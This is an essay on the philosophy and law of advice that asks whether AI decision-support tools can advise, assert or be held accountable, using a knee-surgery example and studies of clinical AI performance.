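# Advisors and Decision-Support Tools: Accountability and Moral Agency in Professional Judgement

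## Advising, assisting and answering for a recommendation

People who have to decide something outside their expertise get advice from doctors, lawyers and friends, and information from printed charts, calculators and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these tools now also recommend what to do. Advising means helping someone decide what to do by recommending or reasoning with them, while the decision stays theirs. A decision-support tool supplies information, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Because these definitions are similar, people disagree about whether a tool can advise. Some hold that advice needs a speaker who can answer for it. Others hold that reliability is enough, that the people behind a system can answer for its advice, or that an AI system could answer for itself.

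A patient with a worn knee is deciding whether to have it replaced. A calculator in the clinic uses his age, weight and medical history to estimate a 4% risk (an invented figure) of a serious complication. The surgeon looks at the same screen, asks how he manages stairs and how he sleeps, and says, "I would have the operation."

The calculator shows him that about four in a hundred patients like him would have a serious complication. It doesn't account for how much the pain matters to him, what he loses by waiting a year, or whether the risk is worth taking. The surgeon's four-word sentence covers all of that, but it is slightly ambiguous. She might only be saying what she would want for her own knee, without yet saying anything about his.

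Suppose he has the operation and gets a serious infection, although everyone in the operating theatre did their job properly. He can go back to the surgeon and ask why she thought it was a good idea, whether she had allowed for his diabetes, and whether she still thinks so. She can defend what she said or admit that she was wrong. If it turns out that she never read his notes, he can blame her, complain to the hospital and perhaps sue. He can also find out which patients the calculator's 4% came from and how well its predictions have held up, but he will have to get this from a person or from a document that a person wrote. His infection does not show that the number was wrong, since some patients with a 4% risk will get an infection.

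### Judgement and decision support

The surgeon was exercising professional judgement, which means using training and experience to decide a case that no rule settles. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that where infallible rules exist, as geometry supplies for engines and buildings, knowing them makes someone a better adviser than any amount of experience could, but that where there are none, the person with the most experience of that kind of business judges best. Estimating complication rates has become somewhat more rule-based. Deciding whether to operate mostly has not, because no formula can weigh a 4% risk and a run of bad nights to determine whether surgery is the right choice.

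Clinical decision support usually leaves the final decision to a person. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, describes systems that suggest diagnoses, flag anomalies or bring up relevant information while clinicians keep final authority and accountability. How much control that authority gives people in practice varies. One participant in the same study, describing a different workplace, said that the AI's recommendation "becomes the starting point" and that the organisation expected people to begin from it.

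The word "advisor" doesn't reliably distinguish advisors from decision-support tools. *AI as IA* (2025), a discussion of AI as a way to extend human intellect, describes "AI advisors" as the next step after tools like satellite navigation and discusses clinical decision support under the same heading. The form of the output doesn't settle the distinction either. If the calculator displayed "surgery recommended" under the 4%, the patient would have a recommendation from it, but he could still ask only the surgeon about it.

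### What advising is

The philosopher David Gauthier, writing about practical reasoning in 1963, called advice "a device to bring one person's judgement to bear on the problems of another". On his account, both the problem and the decision belong to the advisee, so a speaker who tries to make the decision and impose it is no longer advising.

Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, develops a full theory of advising. Most earlier philosophers of language treated advising as a single type of speech act, either a way of directing the hearer, like an order, or a way of telling the hearer what is good for them, like an assertion. Both camps tended to picture an ignorant advisee deferring to a wise advisor. Habgood-Coote thinks both were wrong, because people advise in too many different ways. They may recommend an action ("take up running"), state a fact ("there are frogs on the cycle path")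 or only ask questions. In one example, Fred is thinking of moving away from his home town while his partner stays. His friend Alex asks him about the relationship, ways of handling the distance, and what his partner thinks. She recommends nothing and tells him no relevant facts. Habgood-Coote says she has still advised him, and calls this adviceless advising.

These cases all involve a kind of shared thinking that Habgood-Coote calls collaborative deliberation. The advisor and advisee think together about a problem that is the advisee's responsibility, treating it, in a sort of make-believe, as a shared concern. Outside the make-believe, the problem and the reasons that bear on it are still the advisee's, and he still has to resolve it. The advisor takes on no commitments about what the advisee will do. Hannah is advising Tariq when she draws up a marathon plan for him. But if she starts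 ringing him early in the morning to get him out of bed for training, she has slipped into planning jointly with him, and he could tell her to go away.

This bears on the knee in two ways. First, the surgeon's "I would have it" counts as advising only if she is thinking from the patient's goals, since a recommendation that rests solely on the speaker's own desires does not qualify. Second, stating facts can be a way of advising. Habgood-Coote gives the case of a financial advisor who states facts relevant to an investment and never hints at where to invest. So the 4% can be advice even though it is only information, and when the surgeon reads it aloud to help the patient decide, she is advising him. Whether the calculator advises him depends on whether it can take part in thinking through his problem with him, which seems unlikely for a device that returns a percentage for three inputs.

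*A theory of advice*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defines advice differently. It holds that someone advises a person to do something when they communicate about it in a way that intentionally presents it as worth reasoning to. A bare 4% would count as advice only if someone meant it to present the operation that way. Hinchman (2005) thought that advisors invite their hearers to treat the advising itself as a reason to act. In *How to Guide with Words*, Kim (2025) discusses five rules for advice proposed by the philosopher Marina Sbisà. They include requirements that the speaker have authority and competence in the matter and that the addressee be free to choose between courses of action. Kim finds authority too strict, since friends advise each other without it, and replaces it with knowledge. People's reactions reflect the addressee's freedom to choose, since a patient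 who declines a doctor's recommendation is rarely blamed the way a soldier is for ignoring a command.

### If the patient decides, what does the surgeon answer for?

All these accounts leave the decision with the advisee. But if the patient decided, the infection looks like a consequence of his decision, and it is hard to see what the surgeon could still be responsible for.

Hobbes accepted the puzzle's conclusion. He argued that whoever asks for counsel "cannot in equity accuse or punish it", because asking permits the counsellor to say what he thinks best, and the person who demands counsel is its author. But permission to say what one thinks best does not cover careless or false advice. Hobbes also set strict standards for counsel. A good counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he counsels, he should reason as clearly as the evidence allows, and he should not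 presume to advise on business that he has not studied at length. A surgeon who recommends an operation without reading the notes has fallen short of those standards, whatever the patient then does.

A milder version of Hobbes's view is common in public life. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, observes that people generally blame the official who made a bad decision and excuse the adviser, unless the adviser deceived the official or did some other wrong that the official could not have been expected to allow for. Three defences support this habit: that the adviser did not cause the decision, that he did not intend the result, and that deciding was somebody else's role. Thompson rejects each as a complete test of responsibility but grants that each, suitably modified, may have a place in a full account. He was writing about government and suspected that any general theory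 would have to be built up by considering one kind of advising at a time. That caution seems sensible for medicine, where the person who decides usually knows far less than the person who advises.

It seems that one person can share the blame for another's free choice. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's action, and so causes it, can be fully blameworthy for it, though not necessarily the only one to blame. If that is right, a patient's freedom to refuse does not by itself clear a surgeon who pushed him into an unnecessary operation.

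Separating responsibility for the recommendation from responsibility for the outcome resolves the puzzle. The surgeon is responsible for the recommendation because she chose to make it, on the evidence she had looked at. Her responsibility for the infection needs a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if the agent knew or should have known that it was likely to have that effect. The surgeon's recommendation helped to bring about the operation, the operation led to the infection, and she had seen the 4% figure. So she may bear some responsibility for the infection, but it does not follow that she is to blame for it. If the advice was sound, she was not to blame for giving it, so blame for the infection cannot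 derive from it.

The separation works in the other direction too. Suppose two surgeons recommend the operation without reading the notes. One patient recovers well and the other gets the infection. The recommendations were equally bad, and both surgeons ought to be able to say why they made them. Philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon whose patient got the infection is more to blame. Those who accept moral luck, the idea that factors outside a person's control can change how we should judge them, can say she is. Others think blame depends only on the surgeons' states of mind, which were the same.

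*Scope of an adviser’s duty of care*, by Charles Russell Speechlys, explains that in English law, someone who negligently advised a client on what to do used to be liable for all the foreseeable loss from that course of action. Someone who negligently supplied information was liable only for the consequences of the information being wrong. Most real cases fell between the two. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court said that the distinction should not be a "rigid strait jacket", as the law firm Bird & Bird reports, and looked to the purpose for which the client had sought help.

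One of the court's cases that year was medical. Ms Meadows went to her general practice in 2006 to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a bleeding disorder (UK Supreme Court press summary, 2021). The tests showed only that she did not have the disease herself, but Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she was not a carrier. Her son was later born with haemophilia, and he also has autism. The court held Khan liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism, because her duty was to advise on the haemophilia gene (Horwich Farrelly, *Insight 202*, 2022). By the same reasoning, if the knee patient consulted a doctor only about whether his heart could stand the anaesthetic, and the doctor got that wrong, the doctor would not be liable for an implant that worked loose.

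### Trust and reliance

The patient relies on both the calculator and the surgeon, but perhaps not in the same way. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, to rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen. This doesn't require certainty, so the patient can doubt the 4% and still book time off work based on it.

Annette Baier, whose 1986 account of trust is the starting point for most later writers, wrote that trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the difference with an alarm clock. Someone who relies on the clock and oversleeps when it breaks may be disappointed, but not betrayed. Similarly, the patient may be disappointed if the calculator's figure turns out to be badly off, but he has been betrayed if he learns that the surgeon recommended the operation to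 fill her list.

Most cases of poor advice are less dramatic than that. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises later writers for quoting Baier on betrayal but leaving out the phrase "or at least let down". The phrase fits a surgeon who meant well but was a bit careless, since "betrayed" would be too strong.

Philosophers have not settled what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections: people trust strangers without assuming goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Other theorists treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Their view makes the difference between depending on a surgeon and depending on a calculator much smaller, and critics object that it leaves no difference between trust and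 mere reliance.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has had several meanings so far. The loosest is causal. A faulty calculator can be responsible for a bad decision in the way that ice is responsible for a fall, but causing the outcome doesn't make either one morally responsible.

Gary Watson's 1996 work, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An act or judgement is attributable to an agent when it expresses her own values. An agent is accountable when other people make demands on her and can fittingly blame or sanction her, or require her to make amends, if she fails to meet them. An agent may be responsible in the first sense but not the second, because blame and sanctions raise questions of fairness. For example, a surgeon who trained in a department where everybody operated too readily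 may recommend surgery because she has come to value it too highly. The recommendation expresses her values, but it is less clear whether it is fair to blame her in full for holding them. Some philosophers deny that the two kinds of responsibility can differ in this way, and say that if the judgement is really hers, she is also to blame for it.

David Shoemaker added answerability to attributability and accountability in work from 2011 and 2015. In his scheme, attributability concerns a person's character, accountability concerns her regard for others, and answerability concerns her judgements about what there is reason to do. Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use "answerability" for something closer to attributability, and Derk Pereboom uses it in yet another sense. What matters for advice is that others can ask an answerable agent for her reasons, and she must then defend them or withdraw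 what she said. Habgood-Coote finds this openness to challenge in advising itself. A teenager whose parent orders him home by 10:30 can only plead with the parent to reconsider. But if the parent advises him to drink no more than two beers, he can ask what would be so bad about a third, and if he wins the argument, the parent has to withdraw the advice.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist where nobody was morally at fault. Thompson retells an extreme example in which Chinese emperors are said to have had ministers pickled in brine when decisions went wrong, whatever the reason. By contrast, a surgeon who gives lazy advice that does no harm is morally at fault but probably has nothing to pay.

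| | The surgeon's "I would have it" | The calculator's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance or trust | The patient relies on her and can also trust her, so she can let him down or betray him | The patient relies on it; a bad figure can only disappoint him |
| Attributability | Her recommendation expresses how she weighs his pain against the risk | The figure comes from data and a formula; any values in it are its makers' |
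| Answerability | He can ask for her reasons, and she must defend or withdraw the recommendation | He can look into the method, but a person has to explain or correct it |
| Accountability | If she was careless, he can fittingly blame her and expect an apology | Blame has no point here, though it may have one for the people who built or chose it |
| Liability | She or her employer may owe him compensation | It can owe nothing; a maker or a hospital might |

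The right-hand column describes a simple calculator. The column would be harder to fill in for a system that replied in full sentences when the patient asked the reason for its recommendation.

The middle rows depend on the idea of a moral agent, an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Normal adults are the standard case. Philosophers generally think very young children and animals lack the necessary powers, and many hold that a moral agent must be able to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Philosophers disagree about what else moral agency requires and whether any AI system could have it.

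## The view that advice needs a speaker who can answer for it

Some philosophers hold that advice must come from someone who can answer for it. On their view, a machine that displays "surgery recommended" has not given the patient advice, however well it replies when the patient asks for its reasons. They draw on theories of telling, asserting and trusting, and on the law of professional duties, though some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

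### Advice as an invitation to trust

The philosopher Edward Hinchman distinguishes two ways of getting someone to do what he sees no reason to do: working on him with threats, flattery or incentives, and reasoning with him. In *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman argues that an advisor can do the second by inviting him to trust her. If she deserves his trust, the invitation itself gives him a reason to act. Hinchman accepts that advisors often just supply useful information or raise someone's spirits instead, which helps him act on reasons he already has.

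An invitation may seem an odd kind of reason. If the surgeon's recommendation counts in favour of the operation, that is presumably because surgeons are usually right about such things. Her recommendation would then be another piece of evidence, like the calculator's 4%.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, a companion paper, tries to show that telling someone something invites their trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he understands her but doesn't think he now has any reason at all to believe it, she would feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he doubted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. In Hinchman's view, she feels slighted because the man has turned down her invitation. She meant him to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising that she was offering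 him one.

Making the offer obligates the speaker. If someone later challenges the man about the time, he can ask the woman for a reason to believe what she told him, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Hinchman thinks only the person she told is entitled to make this complaint. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who advises the knee patient to have the operation takes on part of the responsibility for the patient's belief that he should have it.

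In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman says that someone who merely relies on a speaker typically has her track record to go on, while someone who trusts her may have no record to look at. He must, however, be alert enough to stop relying on her if signs of unreliability turn up. A patient who has never met the surgeon and has no figures on her past operations could therefore reasonably act on her advice, so long as he has some indication that she isn't purely out for herself and nothing suggests that she is incompetent. Hinchman thinks that in a trustworthy enough community, people could have some reason to follow even a stranger's advice, such as that of a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a sign offering it free.

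Other philosophers are stricter than Hinchman. Elizabeth Fricker, whose work on testimony he discusses, holds that an adult hearer needs good evidence that the speaker is reliable on the matter at hand. If the same is true of advice, the surgeon and the calculator are much more alike than Hinchman thinks, because the patient needs a track record for both, or a substitute such as a medical licence.

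Reliability still matters on Hinchman's account, because an invitation from the surgeon gives the patient a reason only if the surgeon is in fact reliable. Hinchman also denies that trust is a moral relation as such, since a person can betray someone's trust without any ill will, by misunderstanding what she had undertaken to do. So his theory requires an advisor who can take on an obligation to the advisee, but who may not need to be a full moral agent.

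Hinchman sets aside people who only pass on someone else's advice. Such a speaker may ask her hearer to believe that the other person thinks he should act, without asking him to take her own word that he should. A surgeon who reads "surgery recommended" off the screen and adds nothing is in much the same position. If the machine hasn't advised the patient either, then nobody has advised him, even though he has heard a recommendation.

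### The testimony gap

Hinchman describes what people do when they tell and advise, but he doesn't show that a machine couldn't do it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, try to supply that step. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Asserting something is an act, and whoever does it takes on responsibility for justifying what they have asserted.
2. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does.
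3. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony justifies belief or action only if a person takes responsibility for it.
5. So a machine's outputs justify belief or action only when a person vouches for them.

Vouching here means taking responsibility for the quality of the machine's output. Sparrow and Flenady say the outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless someone vouches for them. The name "testimony gap" echoes the better-known "responsibility gap", in which someone seems to deserve an answer for a harm but nobody is fittingly responsible for it.

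The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that making a claim commits the speaker to other claims. Anyone who says that a pipe is made wholly of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Claims also commit the speaker to act. In one of his examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't know that this would be a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, so Brandom thinks the child can't really mean it.

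Brandom's best-known example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It hardly ever gets this wrong. A person who says that a ball is red also commits herself to the ball being coloured and not green, and other people can hold her to that or use her claim in their own reasoning. The parrot makes no such commitments, and Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument that labels red things without describing them.

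Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. They admit that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, so a system may be able to trace connections between claims that the parrot cannot. But they say it could not stop when a traffic light turned red, or take responsibility if it failed to. Driverless cars now stop at red lights, which weakens the first point. That leaves responsibility to support the comparison, so the argument depends on the second premise.

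They describe that premise as close to a consensus in AI ethics, but they also give their own reason for it. They argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we tell remorse from mere irritation by faces and tones of voice. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They acknowledge that this part is controversial, but point out that any other reason for denying that machines can be responsible would support their argument equally well.

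The fourth step is a bigger problem, and Brandom himself supplies the objection. In a footnote that Sparrow and Flenady quote, he allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that there is something red in front of the parrot, because the two reliably go together, as do a photocell's response and the light that triggers it. So the listener has a reason for belief even though nobody has made a claim that they would have to defend. Similarly, a parent who hears from the two-year-old that the house is on fire should go and look, whatever the child understands.

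Sparrow and Flenady would say that people who think they are relying on a machine are really relying on a person who has vouched for it, nearly always its designer, its manufacturer or a regulator. This is often true, and it probably explains why nobody worries about relying on a kitchen scale. But they also discuss someone who watches a machine over time and concludes that it tracks something in the world. They say the observer is responsible for that belief. She is, but she would also be responsible for believing there was a forest fire because she saw smoke, which is evidence that no one has to vouch for.

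Towards the end of the paper they also concede that a person vouching for a machine need not always explain how it works. It may be enough that the person has a record of sound judgement and has observed the machine to be reliable over time. In that case, the machine's reliability seems to be what justifies trusting its advice, and the person's role is to check that reliability.

### Can a machine assert anything?

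Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion about assertion without claiming that machine outputs are worthless as evidence. They argue that an entity that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and must be open to sanction by the agents it deals with.

Butlin and Viebahn think that a language model that has had only its initial training fails the first condition, because it has learned to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be false. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards some goal. If the goal is correctness, or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to the available evidence), describing things accurately may become part of what the outputs are for. So Butlin and Viebahn accept that some fine-tuned models may meet the condition.

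Butlin and Viebahn think these models still fail the second requirement, which rests on the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a discussion of whether chatbots can assert, explains that speakers are sanctioned through their credibility. Hearers have to keep track of how credible a speaker is, and losing credibility has to penalise the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a sophisticated thermometer that meets their other requirements, and find it implausible that it asserts anything or that anyone could sanction it. Users can stop believing a chatbot, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think this penalises the chatbot either, though future systems might differ.

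Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A cooperative speaker takes account of what her hearer is trying to find out. Almotahari regards this as a form of respect that calls for respect in return. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is in mid-answer owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot was not showing its user any respect, because otherwise the user would owe it some.

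The observation about the browser tab seems right, but it may have a simpler explanation. Almotahari suggests that language models have no claim to respect because rudeness can't make them feel small or otherwise harm them as it harms people. A system might be unable to suffer that harm and still keep track of what its user wants to know. Almotahari would answer that keeping track in this way is not the attitude that underlies human conversation. That answer leaves open whether the difference matters to a user who only wants a correct answer.

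Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), are suspicious of this kind of argument. Philosophers based their theories of assertion on human speakers, so it is unsurprising that machines don't fit them. They predict that these theories will turn out to be parochial, and that a more abstract notion of assertion will cover machines too. This is a fair warning about definitions, but someone still has to say what the more abstract notion keeps. If it doesn't include the possibility of holding speakers to what they said, it leaves out what mattered to the knee patient after his infection.

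Even if machines can't assert, they may still be able to advise. In Habgood-Coote's example, Alex advised Fred about moving away just by asking him questions. A system that asked the patient equally good questions would not be asserting anything, so Butlin and Viebahn's argument would not rule it out as an advisor. To rule it out, one has to draw on Hinchman and claim that the questions count as advising only if the asker has taken on some obligation to the patient.

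### Fiduciaries and car mechanics

The law already treats some advisors as having taken on an obligation of this kind. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty and care to someone who depends on another's judgement. According to Laby's *Advisors as Fiduciaries*, most legal scholars tie this duty to control. On this view, a trustee is a fiduciary because he has power over someone else's property and might abuse it. Laby thinks control can't fully explain the duty, because American courts often treat doctors, lawyers and investment advisors as fiduciaries even though they often have no control over their clients' affairs.

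Laby's explanation borrows from Hinchman. An advisor presents herself as seeing the client's interests at least as well as he does and asks him to trust her view, even where it conflicts with his own. This leaves him open to harm if she is careless or has something to gain. A duty of loyalty forbids her to exploit him, and a duty of care requires her to prepare her advice carefully. Laby thinks she has these duties because she sought the client's trust, even if he doesn't end up trusting her.

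*Burdett v. Miller*, a 1992 federal appeals case, concerned Robert Miller, an accountant who had befriended Patricia Burdett when she took a class he taught. He prepared her tax returns and later, at her request, helped her with investing. He had many conflicts of interest in the ventures he recommended, which collapsed. Although Miller had never controlled her money, the court found that he was a fiduciary because he had presented himself as an expert and encouraged her to rely on him.

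A car mechanic also knows more than the customer and advises him on what to do, but American courts don't usually treat mechanics as fiduciaries. Laby explains this by looking at how a person presents herself, whether advice is her main job and what the customer is paying for. The mechanic offers repairs, and the customer pays for a car that works. She still owes him honesty and care. Robert Flannigan, whom Laby discusses, would extend fiduciary liability to mechanics because they could replace expensive parts with cheap ones.

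The parallel supports the idea that seeking someone's trust creates obligations, but it doesn't show that only people with those obligations can advise. The mechanic who says that the brakes won't last another month has advised her customer, and he can criticise her if she made it up. In a smaller case from Laby, a villager who points a traveller to the nearest hotel has only informed him. If she adds that she wouldn't stay there and suggests a better one outside town, she is advising him, but nobody would call her his fiduciary. The party who seeks trust doesn't have to be a human being either, since Laby's examples include banks and accounting firms.

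### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a patient with excellent grounds for believing a machine can still be right to feel that something is missing, if the decision is grave enough. Her main examples are a judge sentencing a defendant and a doctor deciding about a patient. She says a human being should adopt such decisions as their own, knowing what each will mean for the life of the particular person it affects. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she thinks it is part of "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons.

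She doubts that AI systems can offer this, because they lack self-awareness and emotion and don't share human vulnerability. Her point is separate from the worry about whom to blame for mistakes. A defendant given a life sentence by an AI system would have a complaint even if human experts would have made the same decision.

Susienka's argument fits judges better than advisors. A judge decides what happens to the defendant, whereas a surgeon leaves the decision to the patient, and a patient who chooses the operation has in a sense borne the weight himself. Susienka comes closest to discussing advice when she criticises professionals who report an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it. A surgeon who read out the recommendation and shrugged would be failing her patient even if the recommendation was correct, because she already has a duty to think about him. The surgeon is at fault in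 that case, but it is harder to see who has wronged a man who uses the calculator at home before speaking to any doctor.

Susienka also says that people deserve a judgement about their own case instead of a report about others like them, and that a probability gives no information about an individual case. The second claim is too strong. The 4% figure gave the patient a good reason to hesitate, and the surgeon's experience also comes mostly from other people's knees. The surgeon can consider things that the calculator left out, such as how the patient sleeps. A better system might account for those too, so this part of the argument may weaken as systems improve, though the part about respect would not.

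She allows exceptions. An AI system may sometimes be the best option available, and people with a history of biased treatment by officials may prefer an AI judge, a choice she does not want to forbid. So it seems that a person can give up the claim to a human decision, and that society can weigh that claim against accuracy or delay.

### Thermometers and overheard experts

A father takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 39.5°C. This gives him an excellent reason to believe that she has a fever and a good reason to keep her home from school. Sparrow and Flenady can say that the manufacturer vouched for the thermometer, and normally it did. But suppose he had found the thermometer unlabelled in a drawer and checked that it read correctly in melting ice and boiling water. Nobody would have vouched for it to him. If he counts as vouching for it himself, then vouching amounts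 to having good evidence that the thing works, and the claim that machine outputs need a voucher becomes the claim, which nobody disputes, that people need some reason to rely on them.

Overheard experts pose the opposite problem. The knee patient is in a hospital lift when the surgeon, who hasn't noticed him, tells a colleague that men with his kind of arthritis tend to regret putting off the operation. If he knows that she is good at her job, he has about as much reason to believe this as the colleague does. She is a moral agent and has made an assertion, but she has not advised him. If she was exaggerating, the colleague can complain of being misled, while the patient can complain only that she was careless. Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, says that someone who trusts a speaker relies on her attitude towards him as the person she is addressing,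 which an eavesdropper can't do.

So people can have good reasons for belief and action that no one has offered them. We should therefore reject the claim that a machine's output provides no reasons unless someone vouches for it. Almotahari, though sceptical of machine assertion, accepts this and suggests that language models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do. Edward Craig called such sources indicators, as opposed to informants, who tell people things.

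The weaker claim, that machines supply evidence rather than advice, is more defensible. It explains why the patient in the lift and the patient looking at the calculator are in similar positions, although only one of them is listening to a human being. If Hinchman is right about trust, a patient can start by trusting a surgeon who advises him and watch for signs that he shouldn't. Before trusting a machine, he needs positive evidence that it does well for patients like him, or the word of someone who has that evidence. This is easy to forget when a system's output is in the first person, as in "I would have the operation", because the sentence reads like an invitation to trust. A patient who takes it as one trusts the system without the evidence he needs.

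The weaker claim depends on what counts as advice. A reader who thinks that advising only requires helping someone reason through a problem, without taking on any obligation, can accept all the points about thermometers and lifts and still hold that some machines advise. The arguments also do not establish that an advisor must be a moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady assume that answering for a claim requires moral responsibility, but the sanction Butlin and Viebahn describe is a loss of credibility, and Hinchman thinks people can keep or betray trust without morality being involved. There may be things short of moral agents that can take on the obligations of advising.

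It also doesn't follow that advice is always better than evidence. A patient might do better to rely on a calculator with a long, well-documented record than on a surgeon about whom he knows only that she has offered her opinion.

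## The view that reliability is enough

A patient who asks whether to have an operation mostly wants to end up better off. Some people conclude that he only needs an advisor whose recommendations are usually right, and that it doesn't matter whether the advisor can be held accountable for them.

Defenders of this view can explain why accountability seems to matter so much. The knee patient probably doesn't know how often his surgeon's recommendations turn out well. He does know that she qualified, that the hospital could dismiss her, and that he could sue her if she were careless, so he infers that she is probably competent and has a reason to take care. Accountability is then a substitute for knowing how good she is, and he would need it less if he could see her results. He would presumably choose a surgeon who is right 95% of the time but can't be sued over one who is right 80% of the time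 and can be.

People can hold this view without thinking that machines assert anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat it as meaningful. Mallory thinks users can still learn from the output, much as scientists learn from instruments, and that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than another person.

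### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán's computational reliabilism is a theory of when people should believe what computers produce. It adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Nico Formanek first applied the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán extended it to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. The definition doesn't mention a speaker or anyone who vouches for the result.

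This view doesn't require the user to understand the algorithm either. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply to critics who want doctors to use only algorithms whose workings they can inspect. Developers often try to explain an opaque algorithm with a second program that shows which variables mattered. But the doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the evidence for trusting an algorithm has to come from outside it.

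A good track record is only part of that evidence, because reliability depends on how the algorithm would perform across the whole range of cases it is meant for. Durán also considers how well it fits with established science and how it stands up to criticism from other researchers. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that used accepted models of how genes, diseases and drugs are related to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could make some patients more vulnerable to other viruses, and the team that had used the system largely accepted this. So people are involved at every stage, but none of them has to take responsibility for a recommendation to a particular patient.

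Durán's main example of failure is a neural network that two computer scientists trained to sort identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. It classified about 95% of them correctly. Durán argues that the scientists still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because the network had no connection with law, psychology or social research on crime. This is a problem for a theory that defines reliability as being right most of the time. A simpler explanation is that success on about 1,850 photos was poor evidence of how the network would do on other people's faces, and Durán doubts that it would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set. If it were, it would be hard to argue that its output was no evidence of criminality, though there would still be strong reasons not to arrest anyone because of it.

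Durán and Jongsma similarly distinguish believing a result from acting on it. They call justified belief "necessary but not sufficient" for a physician to be justified in acting. So if the calculator is reliable, the knee patient is justified in believing the 4% figure, but whether he should have the operation remains open. Anyone who says that reliability is enough for advice goes further than Durán and Jongsma do, and assumes that people can check recommendations for errors much as they check predictions. That requires a standard for what the right recommendation would have been.

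### Formulas, AI systems and professionals

Comparisons between experts and machines are older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared simple statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Each formula made one narrow kind of prediction.

Language models can attempt much more. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At triage, when doctors know least about a patient, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases. Two senior physicians did so in 54.4% and 48.1%. The doctors who marked the answers didn't know which had come from the model, and mostly couldn't tell.

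Recommending treatment is closer to advising than diagnosis is. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists. A panel of mostly specialists rated 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers then tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on these cases. Following a model's recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

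The same researchers ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with whatever resources they liked. They scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than leading models working alone. Those who used the AI averaged 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left out its good recommendations. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' and the AI's.

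In the study, putting a doctor between the AI system and the patient reduced accuracy somewhat, which is a problem for anyone who hopes this arrangement will provide both reliability and accountability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments that found a similar pattern. People with AI often did better than people alone, but on prediction tasks they did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

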